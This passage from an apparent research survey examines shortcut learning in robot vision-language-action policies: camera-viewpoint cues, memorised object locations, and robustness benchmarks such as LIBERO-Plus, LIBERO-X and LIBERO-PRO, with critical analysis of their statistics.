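If each half has one task and one viewpoint, as in the experiment with the two bags, all four entropies are zero and the result is 1. If each half has five equally likely tasks and five equally likely viewpoints, each entropy is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, so $C \approx 9.3$ and the result is about 0.30.

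The value drops to 0.30 only because the denominator has grown. The mutual information is still 1 bit, and the viewpoint shows which half an example belongs to as reliably as before. But knowing the half is now less useful, because it narrows ten possible tasks to five instead of two to one. A policy that ignores the instruction can no longer tell from the viewpoint alone which task to do.

The formula assumes that the halves are the same size and that task and viewpoint are independent within each half. Real datasets can violate the second assumption. In one part of OXE, recorded at Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the lab. The tasks also changed over time, so particular tasks came with particular backgrounds.

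Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit for halves that overlap:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) \le 1 - \frac{C}{C+(4-K)}$$

Here $K$ is the total probability, across both halves, of the tasks and viewpoints they share. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap, where the limit is zero. However, one step of the proof requires each shared value to be equally common in both halves. Suppose the left camera and the tissue bag each appear in 99% of one half and 1% of the other, with the right camera and the snack bag making up the rest. Every value appears in both halves, so the formula gives a limit of zero, but the true figure is about 0.86. Adding a few demonstrations from the other camera would therefore bring the formula's limit to zero while leaving the shortcut almost as useful as before.

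### Changing the training views in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO's ten spatial tasks, in which the robot picks up a bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. They rendered each task's 50 demonstrations from four angles, for a total of 200 per task, using one range of angles for one group of tasks and a different range for another. They also removed a second bowl from the scene, so a robot that followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction would reach for a place with no bowl.

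The experiments covered two policies trained from scratch, Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction, and MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters, as well as a fine-tuned version of the pretrained π0. When the ranges of camera angles were narrow enough or far enough apart, all three policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded on swapped pairings. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together produced some successes. The policies stopped attempting the wrong task before they learned to complete the right one, so success rates alone would have hidden the early improvement. Adding more object positions also reduced the shortcut in the two VLAs but not in Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no instruction to indicate which factors mattered.

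The researchers chose angles near the point where each policy's behaviour changed, and those angles differed between policies. The experiments therefore show that the choice of training views can create or remove the shortcut, but not which of the three policies is most prone to it or how often it would arise in an ordinary dataset.

More viewpoints can also make the problem worse. Xing and colleagues trained MiniVLA on ten tasks, first with two viewpoints and then with a separate viewpoint for each task. The second arrangement had five times as many viewpoints, but success on new pairings fell to zero. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task had risen from about 0.46 to 1, because each viewpoint identified a single task. A lab could easily do this by accident if it moved the camera every time it started recording a new task.

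When the instruction and the viewpoint predict the task equally well, something else must decide which one the policy uses. Xing and colleagues suggest that the input with the larger differences has an advantage early in training. They consider a linear model, $\pi = w_1 u + w_2 v + b$, with both weights starting at zero. For squared error, the first gradients are

$$g_{w_1} = -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,u), \qquad g_{w_2} = -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,v)$$

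Doubling the distance between the two groups of viewpoints roughly doubles $\mathrm{Cov}(y,v)$, so training increases the viewpoint's weight faster. Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel of the image, while the two bag instructions differ by one word.

A linear model is much simpler than a VLA, and Gerigk and colleagues found that the choice of network also affects shortcut-taking. SmolVLA took no shortcuts on the LIBERO data, but when they replaced its vision-language model with an earlier version, the average shortcut rate rose to 45%. The standard deviation across the three trained copies was 26 points, so results from one copy may be a poor guide to another trained on the same data. On a real robot, where the researchers paired each task with both a cup colour and a background, SmolVLA itself took the shortcut in 27.5% of swapped trials.

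Gerigk and colleagues also devised an offline version of the test. They compare the network's internal features for a swapped input, $h(x)$, with its average features for two trained pairings, one with the same instruction ($c_{\text{task}}$) and one with the same view ($c_{\text{cue}}$):

$$m(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

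A positive value means the features are closer to those for the same view. Across 21 combinations of model and camera separation, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. The measure uses only the first image of each demonstration.

### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues tried two remedies on the real arm. One was to add demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras. They call these "bridge" data because the new demonstrations connect the two original sets. Each camera was now paired with two instructions, so π0 could no longer fit the training data using the viewpoint alone. The other was to use ZeroNVS, an image-generation model, to generate a version of every training image from the other camera's position.

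| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success, swapped pairings | 95% interval with 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairings only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| With third object from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| With synthetic views | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.74 |

The researchers ran ten trials per condition. Each row probably represents 20 trials, because there are two swapped pairings and ten trials could not produce success rates of 0.75 or 0.55. If so, the third object raised successes from 4 to 15, which is very unlikely to be luck. The two remedies differ by only four successes, which could easily be chance.

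People scored the shortcut degree from videos, giving a trial 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong object, 0.5 if it hesitated or aimed between the two, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. Each row's score is the average, so 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of trials were clear shortcuts. Xing and colleagues don't report how many people scored each video or how often they agreed. Gerigk and colleagues avoided this problem by using an automatic rule, but it doesn't account for anything the robot does before the gripper closes.

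The third object also gave π0 more demonstrations, which might have helped regardless of the viewpoints. The experiment did not include a control with the same number of extra demonstrations and the pairings intact. A result from Kim and colleagues suggests extra data alone would not have been enough. When they gave their basic VLA a large amount of extra, visually varied robot data, success on the trained pairings rose from 68% to 82%, but success on swapped pairings rose only from 0% to 2%.

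Bridge data weaken the original correlation but do not remove it, because the left camera still never appears with the snack-bag instruction in training. If half of each camera's demonstrations showed the third object, the normalised mutual information would fall from 1 to 0.4. A policy could still fit the data with the rule "from the left camera, move the third object if the instruction names it, and otherwise move the tissue bag". π0 evidently didn't learn that rule, but another policy might. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) reports that policies can handle new combinations of some factors, such as horizontal and vertical shadow direction, but not others, such as a light's position and direction. Anyone who adds bridge data should therefore repeat the swapped test afterwards.

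Changing the training method can also help when new demonstrations are too expensive. Gerigk and colleagues trained the network's visual part against a classifier trained to identify the task from the image, which made the visual cue less dependable and the instruction more useful. For π0 on LIBERO, this reduced the shortcut rate from 99% to zero and raised success on swapped pairings from zero to 48%. The method was less reliable for π0.5, and one of the three trained copies still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

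### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A swapped-pairing test only checks the pairing that the tester chooses to break. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their work shows that shortcuts exist but doesn't identify the ones that policies trained on OXE actually use. There are many candidates, because only 165 of the 182,158 tasks they counted in OXE appear in more than one of its component datasets. Almost any feature peculiar to one dataset could therefore indicate its tasks.

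Testing candidate cues one at a time could miss some of them. In Gerigk and colleagues' real-robot experiment, the SmolVLA variant with the older vision-language model took the shortcut in 17.5% of swapped trials when only the cup's colour was paired with the task, and in 100% when the background was too. They didn't test the background alone, so it may have been the stronger cue, or the two cues may have acted together.

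Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, systematically compared several suspected shortcuts. They trained policies on data that paired two parts of the instruction, such as colour and object, so that every star was blue and every cup was red. They then asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. No action is correct here, so the robot's choice shows which word has more influence. π0.5 followed the colour in about 79% of the rollouts in which it followed one word or the other. Colour ranked first or joint first for all six policies they tested. But the ranking covers only the five factors they chose to compare, so it leaves out cues outside the instruction, such as the camera angle.

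*CUPID* (2025) instead works backwards from failures, using influence functions to estimate how much each training demonstration contributed to a result. In one experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Each motion was more common with one background colour in the demonstrations. The policy often pulled horizontally when it saw the white background that usually went with horizontal pulls, even when this made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44% of trials, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that describes the same experiment. CUPID traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, and rebalancing the dataset raised success to 84%.

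The method did not require anyone to name the background as a possible shortcut, although the researchers had planted the correlation themselves. It identifies harmful demonstrations rather than the cues in them, so a person still has to notice what those demonstrations have in common. A swapped-pairing test can then check whether the policy actually uses that feature.

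## Seven kinds of change in one benchmark: LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change to LIBERO's simulated tasks and recorded which ones caused policies to fail, rather than testing one suspected cue. Some success rates stayed surprisingly high, so they ran a second round of tests to find out why, and these revealed more about shortcuts than the success rates did.

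### How the variants are made

A program creates each variant by altering one of LIBERO's 40 standard tasks.

| Kind of change | What varies | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Object layout | extra objects from a set of 416, or the target's position and orientation | 1,525 |
| Camera | the outside camera's distance (up to double), position around the scene (15° to 75°) or direction (2° to 10°) | 1,599 |
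| Starting pose | the arm's initial joint angles | 1,550 |
| Instruction wording | rewrites by a language model | 1,537 |
| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | textures of the room and work surface | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | three kinds of blur, fog, or distortion as if through textured glass | 1,601 |

Some rewrites add irrelevant context. Others replace names with descriptions, so that a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food".

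Changing the light or moving the camera leaves the correct movement unchanged, but moving the target or changing the starting pose requires the arm to take a different path, so these are task-changing edits. LIBERO-Plus scores all seven kinds of change the same way, by whether the robot completes the task.

The program generated 14,000 candidate variants, 500 for each kind of change in each of the four groups of tasks. Fei and colleagues ran several existing policies on them, discarded the variants that all or most of the policies solved, and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. A score on this set therefore doesn't estimate how often a policy would succeed under a randomly chosen change. Fei and colleagues presented the benchmark at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

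LIBERO-Plus also grades the variants from level 1 to level 5 by how many of four policies solved them. All four policies fail at level 5 by definition, but the grades predict other policies' failures less well. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) solved 53.3% of level 5 variants, compared with 80.4% at level 1.

### Scores under each change

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies, all trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The table shows success rates for six. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster successor to OpenVLA. The version marked "no wrist camera" uses only the outside camera.

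| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
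| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

Averaged across all ten policies, scores fell 62 points with a changed camera, 60 with a new starting pose, 25 with reworded instructions and 23 with new backgrounds. Scores on ordinary LIBERO predict little about how a policy handles each change. π0 and UniVLA are one point apart there, but π0 does far better with noisy images and UniVLA does far better from a new starting pose.

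The camera variants move only the outside camera, so OpenVLA-OFT still had a familiar view from its wrist camera. This probably explains much of its 43-point lead over the version without one. Its score in this column therefore does not show that it can work from any angle.

π0's very low figures may also be specific to the trained copy or the set-up that Fei and colleagues used. On the final set of variants they report 13.8% for the camera and 6.0% for the starting pose. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) lists π0 at 61.0% and 40.8%, taken from earlier published results.

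A small test on a physical robot produced a different order of difficulty. The supplement to the CVPR version of *LIBERO-Plus* describes a cookie-picking task with 66.7% success in the original scene. Background and camera changes each lowered average success by 40 points, while a new starting pose lowered it by 26.7. These percentages are consistent with 15 trials per kind of change, so the difference between the two drops would be only two trials.

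### Why some scores held up

Fei and colleagues first split the layout variants into those with extra objects and those with a moved target. For five policies, including π0 and UniVLA, extra objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it sharply. They conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually was, not what it looked like. This is plausible, and LIBERO-PRO's moved-target tests also suggest it, but a policy that recognises the object and reaches poorly towards unfamiliar positions would produce the same results.

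To explain the good lighting scores, LIBERO-Plus replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts when only the outside camera was black. The wrist camera alone was evidently enough for many tasks, and its close-up view changes less when the lighting changes. OpenVLA-OFT scored 85.8% under lighting changes with the wrist camera and 68.2% without it, which supports this explanation. The complete blackout is harder to interpret, because a policy that had memorised its movements might also fail when every image is unlike anything in training.

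The scores on reworded instructions could mean that the policies understood the new sentences, picked out a few keywords, or paid little attention to the instruction. Fei and colleagues thought the keyword explanation unlikely, since the rewrites that replaced object names with descriptions caused almost no drop in scores. They then ran two tests to tell the remaining explanations apart.

In one test, LIBERO-Plus gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. The policy's success rate hardly changed on the object suite, where each task involves picking up a different grocery item. This shows that the scene alone was enough to identify the task.

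In the other, they kept the object suite's scenes unchanged but named a different item in the instruction. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the rollouts they examined, the robot carried out the original task. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter. As in the swapped-camera tests, the mistake is more informative than the low score, because a policy that followed the instruction but reached badly would have gone towards the butter.

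So the policies handled rewording on these tasks largely because they ignored the instruction. Rewording is a task-preserving edit, so a policy can pass the test without using the instruction.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the models ignore instructions is stronger than their results support. The ten tasks of LIBERO's goal suite use the same objects in the same arrangement, so a policy cannot tell from the scene which task to do. On reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% in the object suite but only 53.2% in the goal suite, and seven of the ten policies did worst in the goal suite of the four suites. Rewording therefore does matter when a policy needs the instruction to identify the task. It is surprising, then, that Fei and colleagues report a significant drop from blank instructions only on the long tasks.

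The rewording score reveals little by itself, as two other policies show. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that receives a skill and an object as separate inputs. It succeeded in 88.6% of rollouts both with and without rewording, because a planner converted every rewritten sentence into the original command before the policy received it. OTTER, which depends on the words of the instruction to select relevant parts of the image, fell from 77.2% to 20.6% in the same comparison.

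The score of Tsagkas and colleagues' policy fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. The policy receives the target's location as a position in the image and learns which arm movement goes with each position, a relationship that holds only for the camera view used in training. It failed from a new angle, but there is no sign that it used the angle to choose its task.

### Stray text in the instructions

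A bug in the released LIBERO-Plus code altered the instructions in most variants by adding details of the intended change, such as camera settings, to the end. *La-JEPA* (2026) and *GenPA* (2026) both count 8,493 affected variants, which is every variant outside the wording category. According to *ELMO* (2026), the extra text comes from the variants' file names.

A policy tested with a new camera angle might therefore fail because of the angle, the strange text or both. *La-JEPA* reports results with the correct instructions restored. Scores for policies built on vision-language models changed by at most 1.4 points, so the fault probably doesn't undermine comparisons among ordinary VLAs. Some policies built on video-generation models improved more: Fast-WAM by 19.3 points, LeapBot-WA by 8.1 and Cosmos Policy by 4.1. Published scores for these models are comparable only if the testers used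 the same version of the instructions.

The extra text has only a small effect on ordinary VLAs. As with their rewording scores, this could mean that the models filter out irrelevant text or that they make little use of the instruction.

### Two changes at once

A real workplace may have a new camera position and poor light at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six changes, running 2,000 rollouts for each single change and each pair. They left out rewording because its scores could be misleading.

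Their measure asks whether two changes occur together among the successful rollouts less often than chance would predict. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each condition has the same number of rollouts, the share of successes that come from the condition with both changes is

$$p(A,B \mid \text{success}) = \frac{s_{11}}{S}, \qquad S = s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11}$$

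The measure, which they call the compositionality gap, is the covariance of the two changes among successes:

$$\Delta = p(A,B \mid \text{success}) - p(A \mid \text{success})\,p(B \mid \text{success})$$

Here $p(A \mid \text{success}) = (s_{10}+s_{11})/S$, and likewise for $B$. Substituting the rates and simplifying gives

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}$$

$\Delta$ is zero when the surviving fractions multiply. For example, OpenVLA-OFT kept 59% of its original successes under the camera change and 74% under noise. If these fractions multiplied, it would keep about 43% under both, for a success rate of 42.2%. The actual rate was 36.7%, so $\Delta$ is negative. It is negative for all 15 pairs, and Fei and colleagues found 12 of the gaps statistically significant.

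LIBERO-Plus takes a negative $\Delta$ to mean that the combination adds difficulty beyond the separate effects of the two changes, and concludes that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable". But $\Delta$ can be negative even without added difficulty. Suppose a rollout fails when both changes are applied only if it would have failed under at least one of them alone. If the two changes break different rollouts, their losses add up. The camera change cost 39.8 points and noise cost 25.6, so success with both could fall to 31.7% without any interaction, which is lower than the 36.7% actually measured.

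The table applies this check to five pairs, using the 97.1% from the main results as the unchanged success rate.

| Pair | Each change alone | Expected if fractions multiply | Expected if losses add up | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 46.0% | 37.7% |
| Background and noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 60.2% | 51.1% |
| Camera and noise | 57.3%, 71.5% | 42.2% | 31.7% | 36.7% |
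| Layout and lighting | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 57.2% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 23.1% | 0% | 19.1% |

Evidence of interaction is much stronger when two changes together lower the success rate by more than the sum of their separate losses, because some rollouts must then have survived each change alone but failed under both. Seven of the 15 pairs do this. The combined loss exceeds the sum by 8 points for background with camera and 9 points for background with noise, but by less than 4 points for the other five, which could partly be chance. The experiment therefore shows that new backgrounds make some other changes harder to handle, but not that every pair of changes interacts.

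The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* uses attention maps, which show the image regions that the network weighted most heavily, to explain why combined changes are worse. In its example, the network attends to a drawer in the original scene and attends more diffusely with a new background. It misses the drawer when the image is noisy, with either background. Since noise alone has that effect, the example doesn't explain why the combination is worse.

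### Scores in 2026

Newer policies do much better overall. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* reports 84.6% for π0.5, tested using a publicly available copy, and 85.5% for its own policy, GAM. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7%. The policy in *MachEmbodied-U0* reaches 82.5%. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ABot-M0 that scores 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus.

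All of these policies learned LIBERO from the original demonstrations. Other policies also trained on changed scenes like those in the test. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) rightly marks them separately in its comparison, and the table does the same.

| Policy | Trained on changed scenes | Overall | Camera | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZimaBlue | No | 86.7% | not listed | not listed |
| GAM | No | 85.5% | 83.1% | 70.0% |
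| π0.5 | No | 84.6% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | No | 82.5% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| ABot-M0 | No | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| Leap-VLA | No | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| ZimaBlue | Yes | 92.0% | not listed | not listed |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 79.5% | 92.8% | 30.3% |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose are still the hardest for most of these policies. ABot-M0 scored 94.9% under new lighting and 94.1% with new backgrounds, about 30 points higher than with a changed camera or starting pose. The policy in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), when trained only on LIBERO, lost 36.5 points from a new starting pose, more than from any other change. *Leap-VLA* reports the opposite pattern, with only 53.5% under new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds. Its overall score is nearly the same as OpenVLA-OFT's,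 but the two policies are weak against different changes.

OpenVLA-OFT's two rows show that training on changed scenes helped much more with new camera angles than with new starting poses. Fei and colleagues made over 20,000 extra demonstrations by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the successful attempts. Replaying works for a new texture or camera angle because the recorded movement is still correct. A moved target or a new starting pose requires a different movement, so the extra data contained neither. The extra data raised the camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the starting-pose score only from 21.7% to 30.3%, compared with a version trained on the original demonstrations from all four groups of tasks.

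The camera angles in the extra data differed from the test angles by only 5°. The high camera score therefore shows that the policy can interpolate between familiar views, but it doesn't show that the policy could handle a camera position far from all of them.

Policies in the other group may also have seen such changes in training. GAM's training on LIBERO included random crops, rotations of up to 5° and altered colours, and it had already trained on 784,000 robot recordings with varied scenes. On the object suite, leaving out that earlier training lowered GAM's score only from 99.6% to 98.4% on ordinary LIBERO, but from 89.7% to 73.4% on LIBERO-Plus.

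Further training can also reduce robustness without much effect on the ordinary score. The GAM researchers tested a copy of π0.5 trained with Spatial Forcing, a method meant to improve how the model handles geometry. The copy scored 94.0% on ordinary LIBERO and 25.7% on LIBERO-Plus. It came from another group's attempt to reproduce the method, so the low LIBERO-Plus score may be due to a flaw in the reproduction.

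Small differences in the overall score deserve little weight because testers run each variant only once. Ma and colleagues accidentally ran 101 variants more than once, and three of these had both a success and a failure. Kinds of change with more variants also count more toward the overall score, so camera and noise each count about 1.5 times as much as background.

### Adding one change on top of another

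In *LIBERO-X* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues object that benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus mostly vary each factor independently, while robots in use face several changes at once. They also object to grading difficulty by how well a few existing policies perform, because the grade doesn't explain what makes a variant hard. Fei and colleagues did test pairs of changes, but the 10,030 scored variants in LIBERO-Plus contain no planned combinations.

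LIBERO-X has five levels, each of which keeps the earlier changes and adds another:

1. Objects move slightly.
2. Objects move further.
3. Their arrangement changes, for example by swapping the target with another object, and irrelevant objects appear.
4. Colours, textures and sizes change, and some targets are of kinds absent from training.
5. The instruction has new wording with the same meaning.

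Wang and colleagues also collected new training data because each LIBERO scene has few tasks and the demonstrations follow similar paths. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Having an average of six tasks per scene weakens the link between scene and task that had let OpenVLA-OFT succeed without an instruction. Wang and colleagues then trained five policies on these data.

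| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2% | 53.2% | 36.0% | 24.1% | 18.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 43.3% | 32.9% | 18.7% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| X-VLA | 30.1% | 22.6% | 10.3% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| π0 | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0% | 17.6% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Average success had already fallen to 11.5% at level 4, and rewording at level 5 removed 28% of the remaining successes. The larger object movements at level 2 removed 25% of the successes at level 1, so by this measure rewording was at least as damaging. Wang and colleagues call the effect of rewording modest because it lowered average success by only 3.3 points.

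LIBERO-X always adds rewording last, so its results also do not show how much rewording would matter in a familiar scene, or whether it interacts with the new objects. Fei and colleagues can measure such effects because their pairs include each change alone as well as both together. LIBERO-X instead estimates how a policy might do when many things differ from training at once.

The time limit may explain part of the low success at level 1. Each rollout can take only 1.1 times as long as the average human demonstration, and Wang and colleagues found that success rose with longer limits, up to about 1.3 times that length. They chose the tighter limit to stop policies from succeeding by repeated trial and error.

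LIBERO-X also tested a copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's extra data. This copy succeeded in 0.9% of level 1 rollouts, compared with 29.0% for a copy trained on LIBERO-X's demonstrations, although the LIBERO-Plus copy had seen about eight times as many demonstrations. LIBERO-X attributes the difference to the variety of movements in its data. However, its data also contain LIBERO-X's scenes and kinds of task, which the LIBERO-Plus copy had never seen. A fairer comparison would test both copies on tasks that neither dataset covers.

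## Object position: moving, replacing or removing the target

The moved-target scores in LIBERO-Plus could not show whether policies had memorised locations or were poor at reaching. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues argue for memorisation, using tests that move the target, replace it with another item or remove it.

### The edits and their limits

LIBERO-PRO edits LIBERO's 40 tasks in five ways, and the main results apply one edit at a time.

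| Edit | Example | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | a red cup becomes yellow | preserved, though a new size may need a different grip |
| Position | the cup and the bowl trade places | changed: the arm must go elsewhere |
| Wording | "grasp the mug" becomes "pick up the cup" | preserved |
| Task | the instruction names the butter, not the mug | changed |
| Surroundings | the main table becomes a kitchen table | preserved |

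Zhou and colleagues set two formal conditions on an edit of kind $k$. The edited component $x^{(k)}$ must stay close to the original $x$, and the edited task $\tau^{(k)}$ must still differ measurably from the original task $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{dist}_k(x, x^{(k)}) \le \delta_k, \qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tau, \tau^{(k)}) > \epsilon$$

They give no values for $\delta_k$ or $\epsilon$, so the conditions set no specific limit on the size of an edit. The practical rules are clearer, requiring new positions to be physically possible and changed tasks to use only objects and actions that appear in the training data. The surroundings edit is less clean than it looks in the table. Zhou and colleagues warn in the software's instructions that changing the physical table sometimes makes the objects on it move at random.

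Each task gets 50 rollouts, so a score for a suite of ten tasks rests on 500.

### Scores after a swap

The main position test exchanges the starting places of two objects. The table shows success before and after the swap.

| Suite | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 98% → 0% | 92% → 0% | 97% → 38% |
| Spatial | 98% → 0% | 97% → 0% | 98% → 20% |
| Object | 99% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 98% → 17% |
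| Long | 93% → 0% | 82% → 0% | 93% → 8% |

π0.5's 38% on the goal suite does not mean that it had a 38% chance at each task. It succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four tasks and in none on the other six. It could still put the bowl in the drawer, for example, but never on the plate, the stove or the cabinet. The 500 rollouts therefore contain little more information than ten yes-or-no results, one per swap. If those ten swaps were a random sample of possible swaps, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

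Some of the published averages don't match the task results they summarise. π0's average on the object suite after a swap is given as zero, but π0 succeeded in 10% of rollouts on each of two of the ten tasks, so the average should be 2%. OpenVLA's average on the long suite with altered objects should be 91%, not 81%, and π0's average on the object suite with reworded instructions should be 97%, not 90%. The altered-object results for OpenVLA and π0 also include rates such as 83% and 99%, which are impossible with 50 rollouts. None of these errors affects the large drops after a swap.

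### How far the target moves

A swap has no adjustable distance, so Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of distance separately. They made ten versions of the object suite, each shifting the target by 0.1 to 0.5 "units" in one of two directions on the table. Success rates fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5.

The original paper does not define the unit of distance. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, found from the released files that each step of 0.1 moves the target 7 cm, so the two limits, 0.2 and 0.4, are about 14 cm and 28 cm. They also reran the test with π0.5 and with their own much smaller policy, RageVLA, using 200 rollouts for each distance and direction.

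| Shift | π0.5, x direction | π0.5, y direction | RageVLA, x direction | RageVLA, y direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7.0% | 86.5% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 44.5% | 26.0% |

π0.5 declines steadily, with no sudden collapse at 28 cm. The last row exaggerates the policies' weakness, because no policy could have solved half of those rollouts. At 35 cm in the x direction, the target is beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the y direction, the files put the basket off the table in four tasks, and a fifth file doesn't load. π0.5 also failed all the solvable rollouts at that distance.

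Even a 7 cm shift is large compared with the variation in LIBERO's own test. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, found that six of the ten object-suite tasks start the target at exactly the same point every time. In the other four, the target's starting positions span less than 2 cm, although the task files specify a 5 cm square.

They then tested how often a controller could succeed on one of these tasks using a memorised location. The hand-written controller received only the task number and went to the target's average starting position without using a camera. It succeeded in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they drew the target's position from the full 5 cm square, it succeeded in 10 of 30, but it succeeded in all 30 when given the true position. A controller can therefore usually succeed in the ordinary test on this task with a memorised location,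 though this doesn't show that any trained policy uses one.

In another experiment, Allada and colleagues moved the controller's grasping point away from the target. An error of 4 cm made it fail all ten rollouts on each of two tasks. π0.5, however, succeeded more than 90% of the time when the target moved 7 cm. A policy that only replayed its old reach would probably have failed as the controller did, so π0.5 must have been adjusting its movement to what it saw, at least over short distances.

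### When the named object is missing or replaced

In their other tests, Zhou and colleagues instructed the policy to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they replaced the bottle with an unfamiliar but similar-looking one, the policy still completed the task. When they replaced it with a can of alphabet soup, the arm made the same movement and picked up the soup. When they removed the target, the arm followed nearly the same path and grasped where the bottle had been.

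The removal test gives better evidence of memory than the replacement test. A policy that picks up soup might be choosing the closest match on the table, but a policy that reaches for an empty spot has no object there to choose. Zhou and colleagues illustrate both tests with examples but don't report how often either behaviour occurred.

The correct response to a missing object is also unclear. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots that ought to decline some instructions, calls this a "missing referent" and treats abstaining as the correct response. Looking elsewhere or asking the user might be just as sensible. But a policy trained only on LIBERO has had no demonstrations of these responses to learn from, because every demonstration contains the target and ends with it in the right place. Its failure to stop is a limitation, but it doesn't necessarily show that the policy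 would ignore the target's position if the target were there.

Success rate cannot distinguish between policies when the target is absent from the scene. If the task is to put the salad dressing in the basket and there is no salad dressing, every policy scores zero, whether the robot stops or closes its gripper on empty air.

A tester has to score the behaviour instead, and standing still isn't enough to count as a correct refusal, because a broken policy may also stand still. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) handles this by pairing each impossible instruction with a possible one from the same starting state. A policy gets credit for refusing only if it can do the possible task and, when given the impossible instruction, suppresses the movements from the original task.

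### Memory or lack of skill

Swapping two objects leaves the named object on the table, so a correct action still exists. As in the swapped-camera tests, the arm's destination then helps explain a failure. A policy that only lacks practice should fumble at the new location, while one that relies on memory should head for the old one.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed after a swap in five object-suite tasks. Five of the six VLAs closed it almost exclusively at the target's old location, which now held a different item. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved target in 42 of 200 rollouts. Most failures on this suite were therefore reaches to the old location rather than inaccurate reaches towards the target.

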